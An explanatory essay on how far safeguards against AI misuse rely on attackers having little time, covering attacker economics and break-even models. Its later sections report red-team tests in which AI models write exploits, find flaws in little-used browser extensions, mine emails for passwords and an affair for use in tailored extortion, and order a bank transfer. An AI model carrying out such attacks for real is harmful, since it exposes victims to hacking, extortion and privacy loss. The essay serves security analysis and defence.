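# How much protection against AI misuse depends on attackers having little time

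## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on attackers' limited time?

People misuse computers and artificial intelligence (AI) to break into systems, commit fraud, invade people's privacy and get help with dangerous projects. Some safeguards against this stop anyone who lacks the right key, however long they try. A patient, skilled person could get past many others, but these still work because such people are few and mostly have other things to do. AI systems can now do much of that patient, skilled work for a few dollars, which casts doubt on every safeguard that relied on such work being rare.

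Suppose a lawnmower is kept in a garden shed with a cheap padlock, and anyone could learn to pick the lock in an hour. Nobody thinks the lawnmower is worth an hour, so the owner may believe for decades that the lock is good. If thieves had machines that could pick locks while they slept, the padlock would be no weaker, but it would no longer protect the mower.

Safe makers have long been frank about this. Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, explained that safes differ in how long they resist an intruder, with which tools, and with how much evidence left behind; no safe resists for ever. The best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, stand for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes, though the testers assume a skilled burglar with good equipment. Blaze also described an early case of automation. A common three-number combination lock may have as few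 as 51,200 combinations that really differ, which is still far too many for a person to try by hand. A motor attached to the dial can try them all overnight or over a weekend. (Cutting into the safe would usually be quicker, so the motor did not ruin the trade.)

### Friction and hard barriers

*Friction* is a safeguard that makes misuse slow, tedious or expensive without making it impossible. It uses up *attacker attention*, the skilled time, persistence and interest that a human adversary can give to a target. A *hard barrier*, such as sound encryption or a missing network connection, still holds even when attempts take no time, effort or money.

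The contrast between friction and hard barriers comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic had spent a month testing how well the company's new AI model could attack software. They wrote that some defences make an intrusion "tedious, rather than impossible", and that the model got through tedious steps quickly when they ran it at scale. They concluded that such defences "may become considerably weaker".

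The underlying idea dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* borrowed the notion of a *work factor* from physical security. The work factor is the effort needed to get around a mechanism, which a designer should compare with the attacker's resources. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker who must type each guess at a terminal, at ten seconds a guess, needs 53 days of nonstop work to try them all, so the password may be good enough. A computer that tries a million guesses a second needs less than half a second.

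But Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the principle fitted computers badly. They pointed out that many mechanisms cannot be defeated by systematic guessing, even in theory, so there are no guesses to count. An attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for an implementation mistake, and nobody can reliably say how long such a search will take. That difficulty matters much more once machines can do the searching than it did in 1975.

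### Language models, agents and jailbreaks

A *language model* is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow some instructions and refuse others. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's parameters. Most of the strongest models run only on computers that their developers control, so the developers can filter requests and close accounts. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot monitor or block what people do with it once they have downloaded it.

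Developers also put protective measures on their models. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, defines these measures by their purpose, which is to reduce the risk that models contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. The measure users notice is refusal. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past refusal, so that the model gives help its developer tried to block through training or filters.

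An *AI agent* is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can run a program, read the output, change its plan and carry on for hours. Its user can also start a hundred copies at once. Tests of hacking ability have changed accordingly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a move since 2023 from questions in a chat window to simulated attacks with many stages. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Borah, 2026) reports that the model in that evaluation was the first to complete a 32-step intrusion into a simulated network, which the institute thought would take a human team twenty hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so it tested the model's ability to sustain a long attack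 more than its ability to avoid detection.

### Time, skill and interest

Attention is really three scarce things, and automation need not make all of them cheap together.

Carlini and colleagues report that their model took hours to write exploits (working code that uses a software flaw to gain access) that professional testers said would have taken them weeks.

Skill is separate from time, since a person with plenty of time may still not know where to begin. According to Blaze, the locks on most commercial safes count as secure only against non-experts. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed that in some settings people's "lack of knowledge about computers" might be all the protection that the information needed. That looks like poor protection now, because Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a way into a piece of software and had a complete,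 working exploit the next morning.

Interest is the least visible of the three, and it may be the one that protects most targets. Ptacek (2026), who spent 15 years finding software flaws for a living, says in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that the best people in that trade will learn the tedious internals of font-handling code because it gives them a way into web browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. He says the same people ignore routers, printers and the databases of regional hospitals. He argues that computer users have owed their safety partly to good engineering and partly to "a scarcity of elite attention". He expects attackers with agents to aim at everything instead of choosing targets.

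There are reasons to doubt that all three will become cheap at the same speed. Vlcek notes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that asking a leading model to find a flaw costs pennies, while brokers pay up to $9 million for an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. Vlcek writes for a company that sells automated flaw-finding, so he has a stake in arguing that discovery is still hard to do well. But the prices support his argument, since brokers wouldn't pay $9 million for something anyone could get for pennies. A researcher Ptacek consulted added that much of the craft at the highest level has never been written down, and that agents may not be able to work it out for themselves.

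An agent can supply patience and some skill, but a person must still have some interest in the target. That interest can be weaker when the agent's labour is cheap, because someone who wouldn't spend an afternoon on a target may well spend a dollar on it.

### The free-attempts test

In most cases, we can tell friction from a hard barrier by asking whether the safeguard would still hold if an attacker could make unlimited attempts with no human effort. This *free-attempts test* changes nothing else, including how fast computers run and what rules the defender's machines enforce.

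A strong encryption key holds up even against an attacker with plenty of time. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine trying a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A short password can also hold up, but only if login attempts are limited. A fast computer could try every four-letter password in half a second, but at ten guesses a day this would take 125 years. A model's refusal generally doesn't hold up, since a user can reword a request as often as they like and needs to succeed only once, although a developer who closes accounts can make repeated attempts harder. An unknown website that relies on nobody having looked at it loses its protection as soon as an attacker finds it.

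The login limit also works against a tireless attacker, because it refuses the eleventh guess whoever or whatever makes it. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, responds to the assumption that such an attacker beats everything, and points out that rate limits and lockouts work just as well at machine speed.

Obscurity has protected unknown websites surprisingly well. *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, written when two billion people were online, asks why everyone isn't hacked every day, given that most users neglect even basic defences. It suggests that the answer lies in economics, an idea that economic models of attackers develop in detail.

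Most real safeguards combine a hard barrier with protection that depends on attackers' limited time. The mathematics of encryption is a hard barrier, but the software that implements it contains mistakes. Carlini and colleagues report weaknesses in the world's most popular encryption libraries, some of which would let an attacker forge certificates or read protected messages. All of the weaknesses were in how programmers had implemented the algorithms, not in the algorithms themselves. Until recently, then, users of those libraries were protected partly by the mathematics and partly by the fact that nobody had found the mistakes, and they could not tell how much each contributed. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them.

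It is not always clear whether a defence is a hard barrier or friction. Placing an operating system's core code at random positions in memory keeps an intruder from knowing where to strike, and Carlini and colleagues count this as a hard barrier. Yet in their own tests, the model got past it on Linux by combining several flaws, and took full control of the machine. The defence makes a single flaw much less useful, but an attacker can work to find more, and by the free-attempts test a defence that yields to more work is at least partly friction. Several thousand scans of Linux also turned up many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but further layers of defence kept the model from exploiting any of them. We can't tell from these failures whether those layers are hard barriers or just more friction than several thousand scans could overcome.

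Borah goes too far in writing that defences which rely on "no attacker would bother" have stopped working, because a safeguard that no longer slows attackers down can still contain a barrier that is hard to get past even with plenty of time. The Anthropic team wrote that such defences "may" become "weaker", and their evidence supports little more than that.

Friction protects laws as well as software. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, treats the tax code as a kind of program whose flaws are loopholes and whose hackers are accountants and lawyers. He argues that such rules suit "human paces of cognition", in that some loopholes have gone unused partly because nobody had the patience to find them. He is confident that investment banks are already using AI to find loopholes, but he offers no evidence. He makes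 a stronger point about repair, which is that a software company can fix a flaw in days, while a country usually takes years to amend its tax law.

### The forecast of 2018

The worry that AI would give attackers plentiful attention is older than any system able to do so. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reported the conclusions of a workshop held in Oxford the year before. It had 26 authors, from universities, think tanks and the AI developer OpenAI, and considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

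Brundage and colleagues' central argument was that AI would ease a trade-off between the scale of attacks and their quality. Phishing, in which a message poses as something trustworthy to extract information or money, shows the trade-off. A generic message goes to millions of people and fools hardly any of them, but makes money through volume. A message written for one victim, by someone who has studied that victim's friends and work, succeeds far more often but takes skilled labour, so criminals cannot send it in bulk. They reasoned that an AI system can do a task more cheaply than a person, and can do it many more times given more computing power. They expected that more people would be able to carry out a given attack, that attacks would come faster, and that targets that had not been worth the trouble would become worth attacking. These three changes correspond fairly closely to skill,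 time and interest.

They added that someone who never deals with the victim may feel less empathy, and so be more willing to attack. If that is right, automation can make people more interested in attacking as well as reduce how much interest an attack requires.

All this was a forecast of what would happen if adequate defences did not appear. The authors had no measurements of AI-run crime because there was hardly any to measure. Agents now run such attacks, including the autonomous campaigns of 2026, and Rescorla (2026) states as fact in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models can mount sophisticated ones.

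No study has measured how much of the protection against AI misuse depends on attackers' limited attention. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into steps and grades AI's influence on each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. The grades show defenders where attackers have taken up AI, but not how many attackers used to stay away because the work was dull. A survey of incidents probably can't measure that, because an attack that nobody attempted leaves no record. Finding out how much protection depends on limited attention requires working out what each safeguard would still stop if attempts took no time or effort.

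## Why are most people not hacked, although they could be?

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, tries to explain why most careless internet users escape harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of people used the same password for several accounts, 41% shared passwords with others, and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Even among system administrators, fewer than 40% had installed a long-available fix against Slapper, a program that spread by itself between vulnerable computers. Yet an estimated less than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year at the time.

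Florêncio and Herley looked for the explanation in attackers' costs and revenue. A criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit across all his targets, including those on whom the attack fails. Many attacks that would work on particular people would lose money overall, so nobody carries them out.

### Weakest links and the sum of efforts

The internet's two billion users can't each have an attacker of their own, as Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. Even if there were two million attackers, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers, each would have a thousand users to deal with. Security engineers, however, have traditionally imagined one defender, Alice, facing one attacker who tries every method until something works. In that model, Alice is only as safe as her weakest point, and if she takes every precaution except one,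 she might as well have taken none. The model can't apply to everyone, though it may apply to a few very valuable targets.

Florêncio and Herley replace the lone attacker with one who picks a method and tries it on a very large number of strangers, without knowing in advance whom it will work on. His income depends on the combined precautions of all those people, so Florêncio and Herley say he faces a *sum-of-effort* defence, whereas the traditional attacker faces a *weakest-link* defence.

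Florêncio and Herley's best-known example is a bank password that is the name of the customer's dog. If Alice has $100 in such an account, an attacker who knows about the dog could take it with hardly any work. An attacker who doesn't know has to look up the dogs of a large number of people. They suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name as their banking password, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of users, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. If these things are unrelated, the attack works on one person in a million. It is also simple enough for others to think of. If a hundred attackers try it, they all get into the same few accounts, and each can expect a hundredth of the money. With $100 in each account, each attacker would make an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

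Suppose someone steals a thousand Facebook passwords and hopes that their owners use them for banking too. If 1% do, and the thief's program can work out the bank username for 1% of those, he has about a one in ten chance of getting into even one bank account. These percentages are invented, but many attacks that look easy fail because small probabilities multiply in the same way.

Careless people benefit from other people's care. The ten most common passwords in a large leaked collection covered about 2% of accounts, so a criminal who tries only those ten fails on the other 98%. If everyone else switched to strong passwords, the last person using "abcdefg" would become safer, because guessing common passwords would no longer be profitable. Everyone could even be careless at once, as long as they chose different weak passwords. A dog's name is still a bad password, because it is protected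 by the effort that guessing takes, and an attacker whose attempts were free would quickly guess it.

Some of the protection comes from banks, though, which can block a suspicious transfer however much time the thief has. Florêncio and Herley's model includes the chance that a bank stops the fraud after the customer's own defences have failed. They think this chance is high, since criminals sell stolen bank credentials for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. We can't tell from the model how many people escaped because attacking them wasn't profitable, and how many because their bank stopped the fraud.

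### What an attack has to earn

We can put the attacker's accounts into one formula, which simplifies the one Florêncio and Herley use:

profit = N(s·v − c) − F

Here N is the number of targets, s is the success rate (the share of targets from whom the attacker gets something), and v is the value of each success. The *per-target cost* c is what the attacker spends on each additional target, whether or not the attack works, and F is the fixed cost of preparing the campaign.

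The *break-even value*, v*, is the least that a success must yield for the whole campaign to pay. To find it, set the profit to zero, so that N·s·v = N·c + F, and divide by N·s:

v* = c/s + F/(N·s)

The term c/s is the cost of the attempts needed for one success. The term F/(N·s) is each success's share of the fixed cost, and it shrinks as the number of targets grows.

Suppose a skilled attacker spends two hours on each target, values that time at $50 an hour, and succeeds 2% of the time. Each attempt costs $100 and one success takes 50 attempts on average, so a success must bring in $5,000 to cover the attacker's time. If preparation costs another $10,000 and the attacker tries a thousand targets, each of the 20 successes must bring in an extra $500. Trying that many targets would also take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. An attacker who works by hand therefore has a high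 c and can't make up for it with a very large N.

Bulk email is the opposite case. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) describes a campaign, documented by other researchers, in which spammers sent 350 million messages and took in $2,800. Only about one message in twelve million led to a sale, which makes roughly 28 sales. If the whole cost was fixed and the spammers just broke even, each sale had to bring in $100. They could tolerate such a low success rate because an extra message cost them almost nothing.

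### Why targeted attackers pass most people by

Herley's 2010 paper models this contrast as a competition between two attackers, Carl and Klara. Carl's attacks are *scalable*, which means reaching twice as many people costs him less than twice as much. Klara attacks people one at a time, so her costs double when the number of people doubles. If she spends an hour on each person, valued at the minimum wage, she can attack 386 people for the $2,800 that Carl spent on 350 million messages. To match his income, she has to make about 900,000 times as much as he does from each person she attacks.

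Klara can't do this just by being more convincing. In an experiment Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing message and 72% fell for one tailored to them. Tailoring made the message 4.5 times as effective, but Klara needs it to be several hundred thousand times as effective.

Carl can't easily copy her, either. Herley calculated that personalizing messages would pay for a spammer like Carl only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each one, which buys about a hundredth of a second of labor at the minimum wage. Mass attacks therefore had to be fully automated, and attackers had to save human work for people who were worth it.

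So Klara has to find people worth far more than average, which is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can tell who they are. Otherwise, she could do no better than pick victims at random. Wealth is concentrated enough. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Klara would be wasting her time on the remaining more than 98%, who belong to the *long tail*, the very many targets that are each worth little. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Threatpost's report of Herley's talk, said that its readers weren't under constant attack "because you're not worth the effort".

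Figures that Google later published fit this picture quite well. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied criminals who take over email accounts by hand. In 2012 and 2013 it counted about nine cases a day per million active users, or roughly 0.3% of users a year if nobody was hit twice. The hijackers got most passwords through phishing, which takes little work per target when done in bulk. They then spent an average of three minutes searching each account for things like bank details, which costs $2.50 at $50 an hour. If the account looked promising, they went on to slower work, such as writing to the victim's friends to ask for money. Otherwise they gave up on it.

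Here attackers ration their attention rather efficiently. This also shows a way around one of Klara's difficulties, because a low-effort attack on everyone can reveal who is worth more effort.

*Hack for Hire* (2019), by Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, examined what it costs to order a targeted attack. The researchers posed as customers and approached 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. They invented the owners of the target accounts and gave them websites and colleagues. Ten services never answered, twelve answered but made no attempt, and five carried out attacks. Those five attacked eleven accounts and got into five, for between $100 and $460 each. Sellers doubled their price when they discovered that an account also required a code sent by text message. One service had raised its price for breaking into a Gmail account from $125 to $400 in two years.

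Four of the five services that attacked asked for no money in advance, so their prices should roughly equal a break-even value plus a profit. These prices are far below the $5,000 in the example above, presumably because the attackers reused their phishing messages and spent much less than two hours on each target. Mirian and colleagues still thought $300 was too much for a mass market. A thief can rarely get $300 out of an ordinary stranger's mailbox.

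### Why rare victims are so hard to find

Attackers also don't know which people will be profitable to attack. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) treats this as a problem of *false positives*, people whom the attacker works on but gets nothing from. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

A person is viable if attacking them would be profitable, and the density d is the share of the population that is viable. An attacker who targets everyone has a success rate of s = d. Ignoring fixed costs, he profits only if d·v is greater than c, where v is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. If one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in more than a hundred times the cost of an attempt.

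When attacking everyone isn't profitable, an attacker has to choose whom to attack. Suppose he scores each person on what he can observe, such as their address or job, and attacks everyone above a cut-off. Viable people tend to score higher, but their scores overlap with everyone else's. If he lowers the cut-off, he reaches more viable people but also more people who will waste his time, and the share who are viable falls. He does best to stop where the gain from the next few viable people would only just make up for the time wasted on everyone else at that score.

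If viable people become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the attacker finds about as many non-viable people around his old cut-off as before, but only a tenth as many viable ones, so attacking there loses money. He has to raise the cut-off until the people just above it are worth attacking again, which takes evidence of viability about ten times as strong. Few viable people show such strong evidence, and he has to leave the rest alone. The number of victims therefore falls more than tenfold, because there are a tenth as many viable people and he attacks a smaller share of them.

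In Herley's example, the score ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. If 10% of a population of one million are viable, an attacker using the most profitable strategy catches about 82% of the viable people, or 81,800. If only 1% are viable, the attacker catches 34% of them, or 3,400. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

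The number of victims an attacker can profitably find falls much more steeply when victims are very rare. Suppose a success gains a hundred times what a failure costs, and one person in 100,000 is viable. A population of 200 million then contains 2,000 viable people, and the attacker can profitably find about four of them. If only one person in a million is viable, the number he finds drops by a factor of about a thousand, so in practice he finds nobody. If a success gains only twenty times what a failure costs, the same change in density cuts the number by a factor of about 3,500.

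The number of victims falls faster than the density for any score of this kind, but the thousandfold drops depend on Herley's assumption that scores follow bell curves. They also occur where the attacker was already finding hardly any victims.

For the same reason, it helps when people are careless in different ways. Suppose there are 10,000 separate weaknesses, each affecting one person in 10,000, so that everyone is vulnerable to something. Using the same score and a gain of twenty times the cost, Herley calculates that the most profitable strategy would still reach fewer than 1% of people.

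Herley considers whether a big enough prize would make up for all the failures. Suppose a success is worth a thousand times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker finds one victim in every thousand attempts on average. His first thousand attempts then have a 37% chance of all failing. If they do, and each cost $20, he has lost $20,000 and can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has a bad plan. A criminal with a limited budget will therefore stick to safer targets than the formula recommends.

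The attacker could also look for better clues, but Herley doubts that he would find them. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the example of an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts when one person in 10,000 is viable. He needs a clue that is 500 times more common among viable people than among others. After decades of work and millions of examples, a mammogram is only about 14.5 times more likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer than for one without. To learn to recognise victims, the attacker needs examples, perhaps hundreds, and these are hardest to get when victims are rare. Both of Herley's answers assume that each attempt takes enough time or money to matter to the attacker.

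Advance-fee scammers email strangers and offer them a share of a fortune, usually stuck in West Africa, in return for some payments in advance. In one collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Naming Nigeria seems a strange choice, since the country is famous for this fraud. Herley argues that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but once somebody replies, the scammer has to write back for weeks. A ridiculous story puts off people who would otherwise take up a lot of the scammer's time before seeing through it.

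This explanation became well known, but it is the weakest part of the argument. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Newcomers may copy the Nigerians who started the trade, and a Nigerian story is easier to support from Nigeria when a victim asks for documents or turns up in person. Ottenheimer's blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, which has the same title as Herley's paper, disputes that the victims are gullible. Ottenheimer and his mother, an anthropologist, collected these emails for seven years and found that the victims were mainly well-educated professionals who trusted their own judgement.

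Ottenheimer may well be right about who replies, but a scammer would want to screen out time-wasters whoever the real victims are. The lack of data on success is a more serious problem. Herley showed why a filter would be useful to scammers, but not that they mention Nigeria for that reason. His results about density would hold even if the Nigerian emails had a different explanation.

### Attackers who don't want money, and harm that nobody counts

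Florêncio and Herley say that their model covers only strangers who want money. It leaves out spies, people seeking fame or revenge, and anyone who knows the victim. In the formula, v is the value the attacker places on success, which for some attackers has nothing to do with resale price. Pluralistic's *Automation is Magic* (2022) compares a burglar, who values an emerald necklace at what a fence will pay, with a cousin who is furious at not having inherited it and may consider it "a prize beyond value".

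A stalker has only one target and may be willing to spend weeks on it, so the weakest-link picture is right for that target. Someone hiding from a violent former partner isn't protected by the fact that most mailboxes aren't worth three minutes of a hijacker's time. The Google figures don't cover such cases, because Bursztein and colleagues left out hijackers who knew their victims.

Governments are another exception. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attack on technology that many AI agents share. In the model, high costs drive profit-seekers to easier targets but barely deter a state that wants to cause disruption. The paper concludes that the record of past attacks, which were mostly criminal, is very weak evidence about the worst ones. This follows from the model's assumption that criminals and states have different motives,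 and that assumption is reasonable.

Fewer people may escape hacking than surveys suggest. Some victims never find out, for instance when a criminal uses their computer to send spam. Others find out but don't report it. When a survey showed a slight fall in unauthorised use of computers, Geer warned in *A Quant Looks at the Future* that the fall was real only if respondents were as willing as before to admit to such incidents.

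Florêncio and Herley's figure of under 5% comes partly from a US Federal Trade Commission survey of identity theft. Their paper *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* describes how unreliable such surveys can be. In this one, the commission threw out two of about 5,000 answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses and tripled the total. But two answers in 5,000 hardly change the percentage of people who were victims. Even if the true rate were three times the estimate, 85% of users would get through a year unharmed, and most of them would be reusing their passwords.

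Most people avoid being hacked in any one year, but far fewer would avoid it over a lifetime. If the risk were 5% a year and each year were independent of the last, about 40% of people would lose an account at least once in ten years. Records of which software flaws criminals exploit are a more direct test of the theory than surveys of victims.

### If attacks cost nothing

The whole theory depends on attacks costing something. Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and disputes the common assumption that online attacks are practically free. If any attack really cost nothing, Herley argues, criminals would use it on everyone all the time, and there would be much more spam than there is. Even a program that finds victims needs someone to set it up. The attacker must also manage the *cash-out*, which means turning stolen access, data or credit into money he can spend, and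 that is often harder than the theft.

Herley also accepts that if he were wrong and attacks cost nothing, his profit condition would rule nothing out, the traditional picture would apply to everyone, and Alice could not neglect any defence. Computer scientists in Dresden who discussed his 2010 paper that June asked whether anybody could make non-scalable attacks scalable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models may soon do this, by making it cheap to find flaws in rarely used systems and to tailor an attack to each victim.

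## What changes in the sums when an AI agent does the work?

An AI agent can change every term in the break-even formula, v* = c/s + F/(N·s). We can change the terms one at a time to see the effect of each, starting with c, the cost of each additional target.

The skilled attacker in the earlier example spent $100 of working time on each target and succeeded 2% of the time. Leaving aside preparation, each success had to bring in $5,000 to break even. Suppose an agent does the same work for $4 and succeeds just as often. One success still takes 50 attempts on average, but those attempts now cost $200. Targets worth between $200 and $5,000, which used to be safe because attacking them lost money, are now profitable to attack.

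The number of such targets depends on how value is spread across targets. Suppose it follows a *power law*, as large fortunes roughly do, so that the number of targets worth more than v is proportional to v^(−α). The larger α is, the faster the number of targets falls as their value rises. If the break-even value falls 25-fold, the number of worthwhile targets grows by a factor of 25^α, which is 25 if α is 1 and about 48 if α is 1.2.

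These figures are illustrative, and they depend most on the assumption that the agent succeeds as often as the skilled person did. If it succeeded 0.2% of the time, the break-even value would be $2,000, and with α at 1 the number of worthwhile targets would grow only 2.5-fold. At 0.08%, the break-even value would be back at $5,000, so the cheaper labour would make no difference. The exponent α affects how many more targets become worthwhile when the break-even value falls, but not whether it falls.

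The number of victims can also grow much faster than criminals' income. When α is 1, there are 24 times as many targets worth between $200 and $5,000 as there are worth more than $5,000. Yet together these smaller targets are worth only as much as the targets between $5,000 and $125,000.

The cost of preparation matters more when attempts are cheap. In the earlier example, $10,000 of preparation spread over a thousand targets added $500 to what each success had to earn. That is small next to $5,000 but more than twice $200. An attacker can reduce this added cost by having the agent try more targets. With 10,000 targets, it falls to $50. A person would need about ten years of full-time work to try that many.

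### When does extra effort pay?

The success rate has been fixed so far, but attackers can often raise it by spending more. Guo and colleagues model this in a mathematical appendix to their survey. An attacker spends C_A on a target worth V, a defender spends C_D on protecting it, and the attack succeeds with probability p(C_A, C_D). The attacker's expected profit is p·V − C_A, so he attacks only if p > C_A/V. This is equivalent to V > C_A/p, which is the earlier break-even rule applied to a single target with no fixed costs.

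Another dollar of effort is worth spending only if it adds more than a dollar to the expected takings, which means ∂p/∂C_A must be greater than 1/V. An extra $10 has to raise the chance of success by more than 0.2 percentage points on a target worth $5,000, and by more than 5 points on a target worth $200.

Guo and colleagues expect AI to increase how much success each dollar buys. Attackers could then profit from less valuable targets and would also persist for longer with valuable ones. In their model, they also assume that attackers will improve faster than defenders at first, which they argue for but don't measure.

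The defender's half of the model is less convincing. In it, people pay for protection only if p < 1 − C_D/V, which assumes that they are certain to lose everything if they don't. But most people who neglect their defences don't lose everything, because nobody attacks them, which is the fact Herley set out to explain.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that agents needn't be expert hackers, since cheap attempts can pay even if very few succeed. This is right only if the cost of an attempt falls by a larger factor than the success rate. At $4 an attempt and a success rate of 0.02%, each success would have to earn $20,000, four times what the skilled person needed. If a second attempt on the same target costs as much as the first and is just as likely to work, retrying gets the attacker into more of his targets, but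 he pays the same for each success.

For the same reason, the strongest model isn't always the best one for a criminal to buy. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) estimated that a full attack uses about 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that developers charge for. At July 2026 prices, that many tokens cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones. These are costs per attempt, and they assume that every model needs the same number of tokens. On that assumption, a model at a hundredth of the price costs less per successful attack if it succeeds more than a hundredth as often.

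### Software that few people use

The fixed cost of developing an attack matters most when a program has few users. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a May 2025 paper by eight researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, begins with a simple model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. That cost depends little on how many people use the program. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. Honest researchers have done the same, because small projects offer them little money or recognition.

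Suppose an exploit works on 2% of a program's users, each victim is worth $200, and reaching another user costs nothing. The attacker earns an average of $4 per user. If the exploit costs $10,000 to develop, the attack is profitable only if the program has more than 2,500 users. If an agent can develop the exploit for $500, that threshold falls to 125 users.

To test how cheaply a model could find flaws in little-used software, the researchers downloaded 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. They gave the code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, which flagged 54 of the extensions as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that 19 were vulnerable, three of them seriously. The model's work cost $270, or about $14 for each vulnerable extension and $90 for each seriously vulnerable one.

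Those prices don't include the cost of checking the reports. The model couldn't produce working exploits to confirm them, partly because this often required opening social media accounts or taking other steps outside the code. If a specialist paid $50 an hour had needed half an hour per report, checking would have cost $1,350, five times as much as the search. Even without that expense, the researchers thought the attack was unlikely to be profitable. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of only $501 for reports of this type of flaw.

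The researchers also reported the flaws to the extensions' developers. One fixed the problem, and the others did not reply. An attacker who finds a flaw in the long tail may therefore have a long time to use it.

In May 2025 the researchers still considered language models poor at finding new flaws in popular software. Claude Mythos Preview made that judgement out of date within a year. The argument about rare software doesn't depend on that judgement, because such software has many easier flaws that nobody has looked for.

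### Demands tailored to each victim

Automation can also raise v, the value of each success. Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files until the victim pays, and they make the same threat to everyone because nearly everyone wants their files back. Some victims would pay more to keep a secret. Until recently, a criminal needed a person to read a victim's messages to learn this, but now an AI agent can read them.

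A criminal who demands the same amount from every victim collects less than the victims would be willing to pay. Suppose three victims would pay at most $300, $500 and $900. The best single demand is $500, which two of them would pay, for a total of $1,000. A criminal who knew each victim's limit could collect $1,700.

To see whether models could find what victims would pay to protect, the researchers used half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of its reports were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% wrong. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password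 was worth more than 40 cents, provided that weeding out false reports cost nothing. (People send fewer passwords by email today, so the number of finds is a poor guide to modern mailboxes.)

Some people were protected without knowing it because conventional software often misses sensitive data in documents that are badly scanned or not in English. Language models also removed that protection. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth of what it had found in English, while the language model's count changed by no more than 6% in any language. In 83,741 pages of poorly scanned American government files on the Kennedy assassination, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers and conventional software found 142.

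Finding secrets was harder. The researchers asked models to describe everyone each Enron employee was writing to, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. This required combining clues from many emails, which no other model they tried could do reliably. Running it on all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars. Two models together also extracted personal information from 540 photos on one researcher's phone, including relatives' birth dates and addresses, and medical information from an invoice.

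In other tests, models used the accounts and systems they had access to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from early 2025, read messages and pictures in a test Facebook account and sent a message from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made five different kinds of web server record their users' passwords, although it failed to restart one of them. It also navigated a bank's website and ordered a $500 transfer, at a cost of $3, with a researcher relaying its commands. The bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would have stopped a real theft however little the thief's labour cost.

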